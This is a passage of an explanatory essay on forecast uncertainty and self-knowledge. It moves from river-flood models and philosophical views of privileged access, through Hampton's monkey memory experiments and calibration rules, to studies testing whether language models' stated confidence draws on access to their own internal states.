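A person can be unaware of a particular event and still know that they are probably unaware of something. Schipper repeats an example from Halpern and Rêgo in which a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist because the specialist may know of diseases that the doctor has never heard of. A forecaster can similarly add a catch-all, "something else", to the list of outcomes.

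Someone then has to choose the probability of a surprise, and the record may be little help. If surprises happen on 0.3% of days, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 days, but about a two-thirds chance of at least one in the next year. A record with no surprises is also what we would expect if they never happened. These figures assume that the rate of surprises stays constant.

New evidence is even harder to handle. Suppose "something else" starts at 0.1%, and the river then rises in dry weather, which the listed causes would produce on only one day in 10,000. The probability of "something else" rises to about 50% if it would produce such a rise one time in ten, but to only 1% if it would do so one time in a thousand. Nobody can say which figure is right without some idea of what the "something else" is.

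An alarm for unusual inputs can work without a probability for the unknown cause, but only if the cause affects a monitored input early enough for the alarm to be useful. If a dam bursts above the gauge, the surge may set off the alarm before it reaches the town. But if the dam is on a tributary that joins the river below the gauge, the town floods without any unusual reading at the gauge.

A forecaster can also widen intervals to allow for past surprises. Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, notes that many intervals already come from the distribution of past errors, and that a good engineer will double them. Doubling assumes that the next surprise won't be much bigger than past errors. Suppose a river model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Doubling its 90% intervals extends them from 0.8 to 1.6 metres on either side, enough to cover 99.9% of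 such errors. If a dam burst and raised the river by 6 metres, the level would still be far outside the doubled interval, and on ordinary days the intervals would be much too wide.

### Can unforeseen events have probabilities?

Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues in the same October 2026 post that most uncertainty can't be quantified. He is responding to the economist Charles Manski, who wants officials to report the uncertainty in their forecasts. Recht thinks only a couple of the many sources of uncertainty Manski lists can be given as numbers. The probability attached to an interval depends on modelling choices that nobody can verify, and the uncertainty in those choices can't be quantified either. He thinks people would rather know what to do if the forecast is wrong.

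Recht (2026), in *Qualitative Forecasts*, is blunter about unforeseen events: "You can't assign a probability to a story you couldn't envision." He adds that a probabilistic model can be defended after any outcome, because its makers can reply that they said there was a chance. That complaint is fair for a single forecast but much weaker for a long record, which can be clear evidence against a model, as the gauge-blind model's record is.

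Bayesians usually reply that any decision implies some probability anyway. Suppose a siren costs £10,000 a year and would prevent £5 million of losses if the dam failed. On average it is worth buying if the chance of failure is above 0.2% a year. A council that discusses the dam and decides against the siren is acting as if the chance were lower, whether or not anyone names a figure. Leonard Savage gave this idea its classic form in 1954, when he showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if guided by probabilities.

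But Savage's theory starts from a list of possible states. Modica and Rustichini observe that decision theory lets people be uncertain about which state is true but assumes that they have the right list. A council that has never thought about the dam won't buy a siren either, but we can't infer that it puts the chance of failure below 0.2%, because it hasn't judged the chance at all. The reply therefore works for dangers that somebody has considered, and Recht is right about individual dangers that nobody has.

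Unforeseen events can have a probability as a group, so Recht is wrong if he means that they can't. A council choosing the size of its emergency fund doesn't have to imagine every disaster. It needs the probability that something will cost more than the fund holds, and past emergencies provide some evidence about that. This probability can justify a bigger fund, but it can't show that the council should buy a siren. Someone has to think of the dam failing before the council can see the need for a siren or give that failure its own probability. Recht's advice to work through possible failures is therefore useful even to a committed Bayesian.

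A forecasting model can therefore report uncertainty about anything its variables express, including faults in its own inputs if a variable records them. With a catch-all outcome or an alarm, it can also report that its list may be incomplete. But it can't report that the dam is missing until somebody gives it a way to represent a dam.

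## When a report of uncertainty counts as self-knowledge

A flood model that tracks the condition of its gauge can report "low confidence, poor data". That report doesn't by itself show that the model knows something about itself, because the same words can come from a process that examines only the river and its instruments or from one that examines the model.

### What philosophers mean by self-knowledge

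In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, believes or wants, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). Knowing one's own blood group does not count. A forecasting model may have no mental states, in which case it cannot have self-knowledge in this sense. But we can still ask whether its access to its internal states resembles people's access to their minds.

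Most philosophers think that people know their own mental states more securely than they know the outside world, and by a method nobody else can use on them. Together these features are called privileged access. For example, someone with a headache knows about it by feeling it, while an observer has to infer it from public information, such as seeing them take an aspirin.

Philosophers disagree about how secure this knowledge is. A person is infallible about a mental state if they can't be mistaken about being in it, and omniscient about it if they can't be in it without knowing. The encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. She actually trusts her mother, so she is wrong about the distrust and unaware of the trust. Few philosophers now think people are infallible or omniscient about all their mental states.

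People can also be wrong about why they think what they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described people who chose between identical products and said they had chosen based on quality, though the products' position had apparently determined the choice. Wilson later accepted that such results concern only the unconscious causes of a choice. They don't show that people are wrong about what they are thinking or feeling now.

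There are several rival accounts of how people know their own minds. On one, a mechanism in the mind scans mental states and produces representations of them, much as the eyes do of objects. On another, people work out their own attitudes much as they do other people's, by interpreting behaviour, feelings and the words that run through their heads. On a third, suggested by Gareth Evans, someone who wants to know whether they believe there will be a third world war thinks about world politics, not about their own mind.

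A forecasting model could easily imitate Evans's method. A program that prints "the chance of a flood is 30%" could also print "I am 30% confident of a flood", and in both cases it would have examined only river data. Critics of the method object that a fact about the world doesn't imply that anyone believes it, so the step from "it will flood" to "I believe it will flood" needs justification. Most forecasters hold only beliefs of less than complete confidence, and some critics doubt that the method works for these.

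Philosophers also disagree about whether knowing one's own state requires concepts. William James held that a person has to classify a state, for example as pain or cold, before they can know they are in it. Bertrand Russell thought that direct awareness of a state was already knowledge, even without concepts or beliefs, and several philosophers have recently revived this view. If James was right, an animal or a program that merely responds to its internal states doesn't know about them.

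### Five models that print the same report

Suppose five models forecast the level of the same river, and one morning all of them print "low confidence, poor data".

The *log-reading model* has read a maintenance log in which a technician wrote that the gauge was damaged. The *gauge-comparing model* has detected that the gauge disagrees with three others upstream. The *rerunning model* has run its simulation 50 times with slightly different settings and got widely scattered results. The *record-reading model* has looked up its past forecasts and found that it missed by nearly a metre on mornings with similar readings.

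The *checksum model* keeps last week's rainfall in memory. It stores the figures with a checksum, a short number calculated from them. This morning it recalculates the checksum and gets a different number, which means a hardware fault has altered some of the stored figures. Someone who saw the rainfall readings and the river forecast, but not the model's report, couldn't discover this.

| Model | What its report is about | Who else could make the same report |
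|---|---|---|
| Log-reading | The world: a gauge on the riverbank | Anyone with the log |
| Gauge-comparing | The evidence: whether readings agree | Anyone with the readings |
| Rerunning | The model: how much its results vary | Anyone with a copy of the program |
| Record-reading | The model's success in the world | Anyone with the forecasts and outcomes |
| Checksum | The model: the state of its memory | Only someone who can inspect the memory |

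When a model reports "low confidence" by reading a log, the report depends on what the log contains, even though the words always sound like a remark about the model. If an engineer replaced the model with a completely different one that read the same log, the report would stay the same. A false entry in the log would change the report even if the gauge and the model were both working properly.

The rerunning model does examine itself, although its evidence supports only half of what it prints. Scattered results are a reason for low confidence but a poor reason to blame the data, because unstable weather can scatter them even when every gauge is working. The record-reading model also learns about itself, as a person might learn from a medical file that they have high blood pressure.

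Only the checksum model has anything like privileged access, and it is perhaps the least impressive of the five. Computers have used checksums for decades, and nobody credits a disk drive with self-knowledge. An engineer could also read the same number by connecting a cable, but the model's access may still count as privileged. David Armstrong, who defended the scanning account of self-knowledge, accepted that a person's scanner could in principle connect to someone else's mind. He thought people have special access to their own minds because of how their brains happen to be connected.

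### What more could self-knowledge require?

On a deflationary view, all five reports are just facts about inputs and outcomes, like the "± 2 g" that a laboratory balance prints after a weight. The argument is that a report of uncertainty is useful only because errors are larger when it appears. A long enough table of inputs, reports and outcomes would fully capture that pattern, so calling the report self-knowledge wouldn't help anyone predict the next error.

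One objection is that two models can have identical records and still behave differently later. If the technicians stop updating the log, the model that reads the log will stop giving warnings, while the model that compares gauges will continue. A deflationist can answer that this difference is also a fact about inputs and outcomes, though ones that haven't happened yet. That seems right, but no table can include every future condition. To predict what a model will do when conditions change, we need to know where its signal comes from, and for some models that requires examining their internals.

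The deflationary view is also hard to confine to machines. When someone says "I'm not sure I locked the door", the remark is useful because people are more likely to say it when the door is unlocked. Gilbert Ryle came close to this view of people. He thought that they learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, with the advantage of always being there to observe. Anyone who accepts the deflationary view for models but not for people has to say what people have that models lack.

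Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance. Self-knowledge lets a person notice a weakness in their own thinking and then wait, check or ask for help. Functionalists would argue that any system that does this has at least a basic form of self-knowledge, whatever it is made of. Psychologists call roughly this ability metacognition. A forecasting model that only prints "low confidence" wouldn't qualify, but one that also requested another reading might.

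As it stands, this is too generous, because the log-reading model could also request another reading. A functionalist can reply that the system has to monitor its own processing, not only its instruments. This requirement rules out the log-reading and gauge-comparing models and keeps the rerunning and checksum models. The record-reading model is borderline because it monitors the results of its processing rather than the processing itself.

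Sydney Shoemaker raised a deeper objection to treating self-knowledge as the output of a monitor. A monitor can break while everything else keeps working, so such accounts imply that a perfectly rational person could be "self-blind", unable to recognise their own mental states. Shoemaker thought this was impossible. A self-blind person might take aspirin without knowing they were in pain, or say "it's snowing, but I don't believe it is". By contrast, an engineer could delete the flood model's checksum routine without changing any of its forecasts.

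Amy Kind replied that even if every rational person can know their own mind, they might still use a monitor to do it. This is a good defence of monitors in people, but it doesn't make the checksum model more like a person. In people, knowing what one believes is part of reasoning and conversation, while the checksum does a single job that the rest of the program doesn't need.

The demanding view requires either privileged access or a representation of one's own states. The case for requiring representation is that being in a state is different from knowing about it. Tiredness may make a person walk more slowly without the person ever thinking "I am tired". Similarly, a system's uncertainty could change its behavior without the system representing that it is uncertain.

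A model can have either privileged access or representation without the other. The checksum model has a private signal but needn't represent what the signal means. The record-reading model could hold a detailed description of itself, including its version number and its average error in each season, without any private access. Even that description might not represent the model as itself. In an example John Perry published in 1979, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn bag, before realising that he is that person. A program could likewise look up the errors of "model 7" without representing that it is model 7.

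The main difficulty for the demanding view is that people may not meet its standard either. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people detect their own beliefs with the same system they use to work out what other people are thinking. That system works from sensory information and only later became a means of self-knowledge. *The Value of Privileged Access* reports that a growing number of philosophers think privileged access to one's own mind is very limited or doesn't exist.

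Defenders of the demanding view have a partial answer. Carruthers allows that people can recognise some sensory states without interpretation, and people also have evidence about themselves that others lack, such as their inner speech. Defenders could also drop the requirement of privileged access and require only representation.

The philosophers Richard Moran and Tyler Burge ask for still more. They connect self-knowledge with responsibility, because people are answerable for their beliefs and can revise them in light of reasons. Someone who says "I believe the dam is safe" has to defend that belief or give it up, and can't treat it as just a fact about their brain. None of the five models seems to meet this condition, and it is doubtful whether infants or monkeys do.

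### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Researchers who study animals have had much the same dispute over experiments. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested whether two monkeys could tell when they had forgotten something. Each monkey saw an image on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from four images. The delay was long enough that the monkey forgot the image on some trials.

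On two thirds of trials, the monkeys could choose at the end of the delay whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong answer earned nothing, while declining the test always earned a less attractive food. On the other third, they had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had no choice.

An invented example shows why the comparison between required and chosen tests matters. Suppose a monkey remembers the image on half the trials and otherwise guesses, with one chance in four of being right. It will be right on 62.5% of the tests it has to take. If it declines tests at random, it will also be right on 62.5% of the tests it chooses. If it instead declines four fifths of the tests for which it has forgotten the image, and no others, it will be right on 87.5% of the tests it chooses.

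Hampton then changed the monkeys' memory directly. The monkeys declined nearly all tests when there was no image to remember, and they also declined more often after longer delays.

But an animal can decline difficult tests without examining its memory. Hampton's later review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, distinguishes private mechanisms from public ones. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to use a private mechanism, because only you can search your memory. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can judge from your training and the child's age. That mechanism is public, because the friend could use the same facts to judge about equally well.

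Public mechanisms could explain the first published evidence of metacognition in an animal. In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin pressed it mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 Hz. The dolphin may have felt uncertain, or it may have learned that tones in that range seldom brought a reward. Hampton suggests repeating the experiment with a new boundary, such as 3,100 Hz. A dolphin that responds to its own uncertainty should avoid the new difficult tones immediately, whereas one that has learned which tones to avoid would have to learn the new ones.

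Hampton considers three kinds of public explanation, and the design of the monkey experiment counts against each of them.

| Public explanation | Why the animal would decline | Evidence against it in the monkey experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the test | Similar tests have brought few rewards | The images changed daily, and the monkeys adjusted to trials with no image and to new delays |
| The animal's own behaviour | It notices itself hesitating over the answers | The monkeys chose before they saw the answers |
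| Competing responses | No answer comes quickly, so declining wins | Answering and declining were never available together |

One remaining possibility is that the monkeys learned to recognise, perhaps from posture, whether they were attentive, and declined when they weren't. But this would explain the trials with no image only if the image itself made them attentive.

Hampton concluded in the review that introspection was the most likely explanation, but only tentatively, because he had reached this conclusion by eliminating alternatives and might have missed some. Hampton (2019) was a little more definite, writing that some of the evidence appears to depend on introspection of private mental states.

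Later experiments have made it less likely that the original result was an artifact of the experiment's design. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found similar results after changing the task in several ways. In a 2025 study, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and during the test.

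Carruthers thinks that even a private signal doesn't show that monkeys represent their own minds. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that an animal's apparent monitoring of uncertainty is better explained by first-order estimates of risk, which are about the world rather than the animal's own mental states. They similarly attribute an animal's search for information to a motive like curiosity, which directs questions at the environment.

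On this account, a monkey in Hampton's experiment in effect asks what was on the screen, not whether it remembers what was on the screen, and its expectations are all about food. If it remembers the image clearly, it strongly expects the test to bring food. If it remembers nothing, it expects this only weakly. Suppose the favourite food is worth 10 units and the certain food 5. With a clear memory, the test is worth nearly 10, so the monkey takes it. With no memory, the test is worth a quarter of 10, or 2.5, so the monkey declines.

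In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), the philosopher Joëlle Proust replies that Carruthers offers too few options, because an animal can evaluate its own mental activity without thinking about its thoughts. Trying to remember something produces cues, such as how quickly and easily an image comes to mind, and these cues produce a feeling that the attempt is going well or badly. Proust takes this feeling to be an evaluation of the attempt rather than a description of the world, and she thinks an animal can use it without any concept of memory.

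The behaviour of a monkey called Baker shows why these accounts are hard to separate. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 1998, Baker saw a list of four shapes and then could either judge whether another shape had been on it or decline the test. When the shape was new, he was usually right, but he still often declined. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was slow on those tests. If so, he may have been responding to his own hesitation rather than to his chance of being right.

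If Baker was slow to answer, Proust could take this as evidence that Baker was monitoring how his thinking was going. Hampton would classify the hesitation as a public cue, because an observer could see it too. Carruthers could say that a slow answer produces a weaker belief. All three descriptions fit the same behaviour, so more measurements of when monkeys decline are unlikely to show which is right on their own.

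Hampton's experiment is good evidence that monkeys use information about their memory that an observer of the screen doesn't have, but much weaker evidence that they represent it as information about themselves. One possible mechanism Hampton lists is a simple "memory flag", which would indicate whether a memory is present without revealing its content. Such a flag would work much like the checksum. A functionalist could count both as basic self-knowledge, but Comstock (2019), who holds that metacognition is always conscious, would first require evidence of consciousness.

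### Treating oneself as a thermometer

A forecaster can also learn how reliable it is without looking inward, by examining its record as an outsider would. Roger White (2009) compares this to reading a thermometer. In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, he observes that we treat other people as thermometers when we take their beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts, and he asks whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way.

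Suppose a flood officer and her colleague are each right 80% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming, and their errors are unrelated. The river floods on 30% of days. If she predicts a flood and he doesn't, their predictions cancel out, and a third party would put the chance of a flood at 30%. If she were right 90% of the time, the chance would be 49%. But she has no reason to favour her prediction merely because it is hers.

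This seems to require people to abandon many of their convictions whenever someone equally reliable disagrees. White argues that the situation may not be as bad as it looks. The arithmetic doesn't always support averaging two people's estimates. If the officer and her colleague both predict a flood, each prediction alone would justify 63% confidence, and averaging would leave it at 63%. Together they justify 87%, because two independent predictions that agree are better evidence than one.

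Sherrilyn Roush turns the comparison into a rule. Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, shows how a forecaster can take account of evidence about its own reliability and still be coherent. If a forecaster's credence, or degree of belief, in a claim is x, and such claims turn out true with frequency y when it has credence x, its new credence should be y:

new credence in q = frequency of q when credence in q is x.

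The engineer followed this rule when she changed the gauge-blind flood model's 90% forecasts to 78%, because floods had followed those forecasts 78% of the time. The new forecasts match that frequency, so the rule leads to no further correction.

Roush defends the rule using the Principal Principle, which is roughly the principle that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should have a credence equal to that chance, unless they have better information. The result bears on Dawid's theorem, under which a coherent forecaster must be certain that it will be calibrated. Roush rejects two assumptions that Bayesians typically make, that people must always trust their own judgement and that they know their own beliefs perfectly. Without these assumptions, a forecaster that doubts its own calibration needn't be irrational.

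A forecaster has to know its own credence to use the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out that a statement about what happens when a credence is 90% doesn't change a forecaster's probability for a flood until the forecaster is confident that its credence is 90%. A program can look up the number it has just calculated, but people are often unsure how confident they are.

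Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to such cases. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that her credence is 90% and a 40% chance that it is 70%. Her record shows that floods follow 78% of her 90% judgements and 55% of her 70% judgements. Her new credence should be

0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 55% = 69%.

The rule also depends on which past cases count as similar. The gauge-blind model's 78% combines days when the gauge worked with days when it had failed, and the rule doesn't determine which group of days to use. A forecaster who knows that the gauge has failed should use 30%, but one who has never thought of gauge failure will use 78% and see nothing wrong.

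Finding out what one believes can itself be evidence. Learning that one already expects a flood can be a reason to become more confident of it, odd as that may seem. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that many people are wrong to think such evidence makes no difference. Suppose the officer sometimes has a hunch that the river will flood and can't say where it comes from. If she has such hunches before 60% of floods and on 20% of other days, noticing one should raise her estimate of the chance of a flood from 30% to 56%.

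### Objections to calibrationism

Calibrationism is the general view that confidence should match expected reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes this as treating ourselves "like measuring instruments". The view is difficult to state in a form that always gives reasonable advice, even though it sounds like common sense.

Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz have compared two principles for setting confidence, and Christensen discusses similar ones. Under Guess Calibration, people match their confidence to the reliability of the judgement they made. Under Evidential Calibration, which Sliwa and Horowitz prefer, they match it to the reliability of the judgement their evidence supports.

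Suppose the officer knows that she is right 80% of the time. Today's readings clearly indicate a flood, but she misreads a table and concludes that there won't be one. Under Guess Calibration, she should be 80% confident that the river won't flood, so her good record makes a careless mistake look reasonable. Under Evidential Calibration, she should be 80% confident that it will. That is a better answer, but she can't apply this principle without noticing what the readings support, which is what she got wrong. Christensen notes that Miriam Schoenfield has raised difficulties for several proposals of this kind, including the one Sliwa and Horowitz endorse.

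Schoenfield discusses a related problem in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. Higher-order defeat happens when evidence about someone's reasoning undermines a belief they formed through that reasoning. Suppose the officer correctly calculates from the gauge and the earlier forecast that the chance of a flood is 97%. She then learns that she is badly short of sleep, and that officers in her condition get this calculation wrong a third of the time. Keeping her estimate at 97% would seem reckless.

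But under the ordinary Bayesian method, she should ignore her tiredness. It has no effect on the river, so the chance of a flood given the readings is 97% whether or not she has slept. An ideal Bayesian never makes arithmetic errors and so doesn't need to allow for them.

An instrumentalist suggests that she treat her own calculation as the output of an instrument. A result of 97% from a tired officer is correct two thirds of the time. If floods follow on 30% of the other occasions, her credence should be about 75%. But she still has the readings. If she takes them into account as an ideal Bayesian would, they determine the answer, and her credence returns to 97%. The adjustment works only if she somehow sets the readings aside.

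Schoenfield argues that instrumentalism can't coherently accommodate the defeatist position when that position involves rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. She sketches an approach that is both instrumentalist and Bayesian but gives up the idea that the usual examples involve this kind of uncertainty. That seems plausible for the tired officer, who doubts her arithmetic rather than the standards of good reasoning.

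Engineers can avoid the problem by giving a second program the flood model's forecast and past record, but not today's readings. The second program can then correct the forecast as it would the output of any other instrument, without today's readings raising the result back to 97%. But it then has no more information about the model than an outsider with the same record would.

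## Whether language models' stated confidence comes from access to their own states

When a language model writes "70% confident", it may be using information about itself that an outsider lacks. Or it may be estimating the question's difficulty as any well-read outsider would, since obscure questions are hard for everyone. The number can be well calibrated in either case, so researchers need other experiments to find out where it comes from.

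### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

A language model writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single digit, researchers can take the probability of that digit as the model's confidence. Raw token probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers divide the log odds by a constant fitted on separate questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which would turn 99% into about 75% in a choice between two options.

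Token probabilities are harder to interpret when the same answer can be worded in many ways, or when the model reasons at length first. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the last token's probability reveals little about any earlier uncertainty.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence, which takes little compute and works even when the model's token probabilities are unavailable. The remaining method is to train a probe on the model's internal activity, using questions whose answers the researchers already know.

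These methods can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model has learned a false date for a battle from many web pages. The token probability will be high and 20 repeated answers will agree, because both reflect how strongly the model favours that date. The stated confidence may be lower if the model has also learned that people often get such dates wrong. A probe might give an even lower figure if similar internal activity accompanied errors in the data used to train the probe.

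Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence on the same questions. For four models answering without written reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence, where 0.5 is chance.

### "Know what they know"

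Kadavath and colleagues popularised the phrase "know what they know" with their 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which found that language models could estimate fairly accurately whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), Yin, Sun and colleagues tested whether 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, could recognise questions they couldn't answer. The models had some ability to do this, but much less than people. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) objects that such work didn't teach models to refuse, and builds training examples from correct answers, wrong answers and a standard "I don't know".

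Yin and colleagues call the ability they tested "self-knowledge", but some of it may depend on what Hampton calls public mechanisms, because an outsider can also recognise a question that nobody can answer.

### The observer test

Researchers test whether a model has privileged access to its own states by comparing it with a second model. The first model answers questions and reports its confidence, and the second, given the same public information, predicts which answers are right. If the second model predicts this as well as the first model's stated confidence does, that confidence is not evidence of privileged access, though the first model might still have it.

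A fair test of whether a model has privileged access to its own states compares it with an observer that has similar ability and the same opportunity to learn from the model's record. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which is still among the best evidence for privileged access in language models. But the advantage was often limited to simple tasks and didn't consistently extend to unfamiliar ones.

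*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two concerns about this result. The models showed strong signs of introspection only after special training, so the result may not apply to ordinary models. A model may also predict itself well because its guesses about any question resemble its own answers. Another model that closely resembled it would predict it well too, so the paper's experiments control for how similar two models' predictions are.

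*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) applies the observer test to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Earlier in 2025, Comsa and Shanahan had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted an accurate answer as introspection if the setting had helped cause it. Song and colleagues compare this to measuring a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake, which lets them report a fever accurately without introspecting.

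They asked four GPT and Gemini models for "factual", "crazy" or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature behind their own sentences and one another's. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about their own sentences than about other models'.

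This is good evidence against introspection about temperature, but weak evidence about confidence. Temperature acts after the network calculates its token probabilities, so the network never receives the setting as an input. It could detect a high temperature only indirectly, from tokens in the text to which it had given low probabilities. Confidence in an answer depends much more directly on what the network has calculated.

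### Predicting which answers are right

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran the observer test on correctness, using probes instead of stated confidence. They recorded a model's internal activity as it finished reading a question and trained a probe to predict from it whether the model would answer correctly. They trained a second probe to predict the first model's correctness from another model's activity on the same question. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

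Across all the questions, the outside probe did about as well as the model's own probe. On factual questions, only Gemma's own probe had a reliable advantage, with an AUROC about 0.02 higher. But Gemma's activity was also usually the best for predicting the other models' answers, so its advantage may come from representing questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models made private information hard to detect. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so using one model's correctness to predict the other's would work about 80% of the time, without any information specific to the other model. They therefore tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

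On these contested questions, each model's own probe did better than the outside probe in all the factual tests. When the researchers added a larger model, the advantage for the three small models was between 0.015 and 0.034. On a set of mathematics problems, the outside probe did slightly better. The advantage on factual questions grew in the later stages of each network's processing. Ashuach and colleagues would expect this if the advantage came from the model's attempt to retrieve a stored fact.

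Testing only contested questions reverses the effect of agreement rather than removing it. An observer that relies on its own knowledge will be wrong on every one of them, so some of the advantage of a model's own probe may come from the outside probe being misled. The published figures imply that on the contested questions from one trivia set, Llama's own probe scored about 0.50 (chance) and the outside probe scored slightly less. Gemma's own probe did a little better, at about 0.53. The result still suggests that each model's activity contains something specific to that model, since otherwise the outside probe would not be misled. But it shows at most a faint ability to predict which contested questions a model will get right.

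*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), first titled *Large Language Models Do Not Really Know What They Don't Know*, questions what such signals represent. As Ashuach and colleagues summarise it, a model shows the same internal activity when it retrieves a false "fact" from memory as when it retrieves a true one. In that case, a probe can detect that the model has retrieved something, but not whether it is true.

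The two findings are compatible. A model could have private information about how well it remembers a subject, much like the "memory flag" that might explain how Hampton's monkeys chose which tests to take. This information would help predict errors that come from missing memories, but not mistakes the model has memorised. A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it states its confidence.

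### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. For the second, the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". A language model's judgement of whether a film review is positive depends on its internal activity, as all its outputs do, but people don't count that judgement as introspection.

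Singh and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity exceeds a threshold. Like the checksum in the earlier river model, this rule could detect tampering without any second-order computation. A behavioural test therefore has to find cases where such a rule and a second-order computation would give different reports. Singh and colleagues think evidence about the internal mechanism is also necessary.

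Singh and colleagues re-examined a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learned from examples to predict labels calculated from its own internal activity. Simple classifiers that received only the input text predicted the labels at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues made some of the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell close to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

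They found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. A model that had learned one fact, such as that the capital of France is Paris, read a text implying that the capital was Rome. It then rated how strongly it held each "belief", using three categories. Llama's ratings were right 46% of the time for the true belief and 54% for the false one. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. The classifiers may have relied on how common the names are, which affects how well models remember facts about them.

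A third experiment, by Lindsey at Anthropic, met the first condition by design. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept directly to the activity of Claude models, which sometimes reported that something had interfered with their "thoughts". Singh and colleagues repeated this with openly available models and added a test in which only the prompt changed, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama and Qwen models often reported the changed prompt as interference too. When given separate options for a manipulated prompt and manipulated activity, the models couldn't reliably tell the two apart.

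The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. They also note that even if a model could tell the two kinds of interference apart, that wouldn't by itself prove second-order computation.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. An outsider couldn't guess the weights from the question, but the models may have recalled a description of them stored during training.

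| Experiment | What the model reports | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Its temperature | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Binder and colleagues | Its own hypothetical choices | Yes, after training | Not shown: it could work out its answer and report that |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Weights it learned to use | Strong controls support it | Not shown: it could recall a stored description |
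| Ji-An and colleagues | Labels based on its activity | Not shown: the input is enough | Not shown |
| Lindsey | Interference with its activity | Yes, by design | Not shown: it could detect anything unusual |

The second condition is very demanding, and Carruthers would doubt that monkeys meet it. A model that fails it could still report its confidence usefully. For a user, privileged access matters more, because it determines whether the model's report contains anything that a second model couldn't provide.

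*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can control their internal activity as well as report it. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, it received a score from 0 to 100 based on a probe of its internal activity, but it was not told what the score measured. Because the text was fixed, the model could raise its score only by changing that activity.

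In one set of tests with four models, the probe measured how positive the model's representation of the sentence was. This measurement rose whether the score rewarded positive activity, rewarded negative activity or was random. Across all the tests, any effects of the feedback were small and inconsistent. A model might still report states that it can't control, as people do with pain.

### How a model produces the number

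In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model assesses its answer only when asked for its confidence, or does so automatically after answering and stores the result. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. They focused on the line break immediately after the answer, where the model's activity can't depend on the later request for a confidence rating.

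They copied the activity at that line break from a question with low confidence into one with high confidence. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised its confidence, and swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't have these effects. Preventing the model from looking back at the question and answer while it gave its rating made little difference. With a short prompt, preventing it from looking back at the line break changed about 21% of ratings, roughly twice as many as in a control test.

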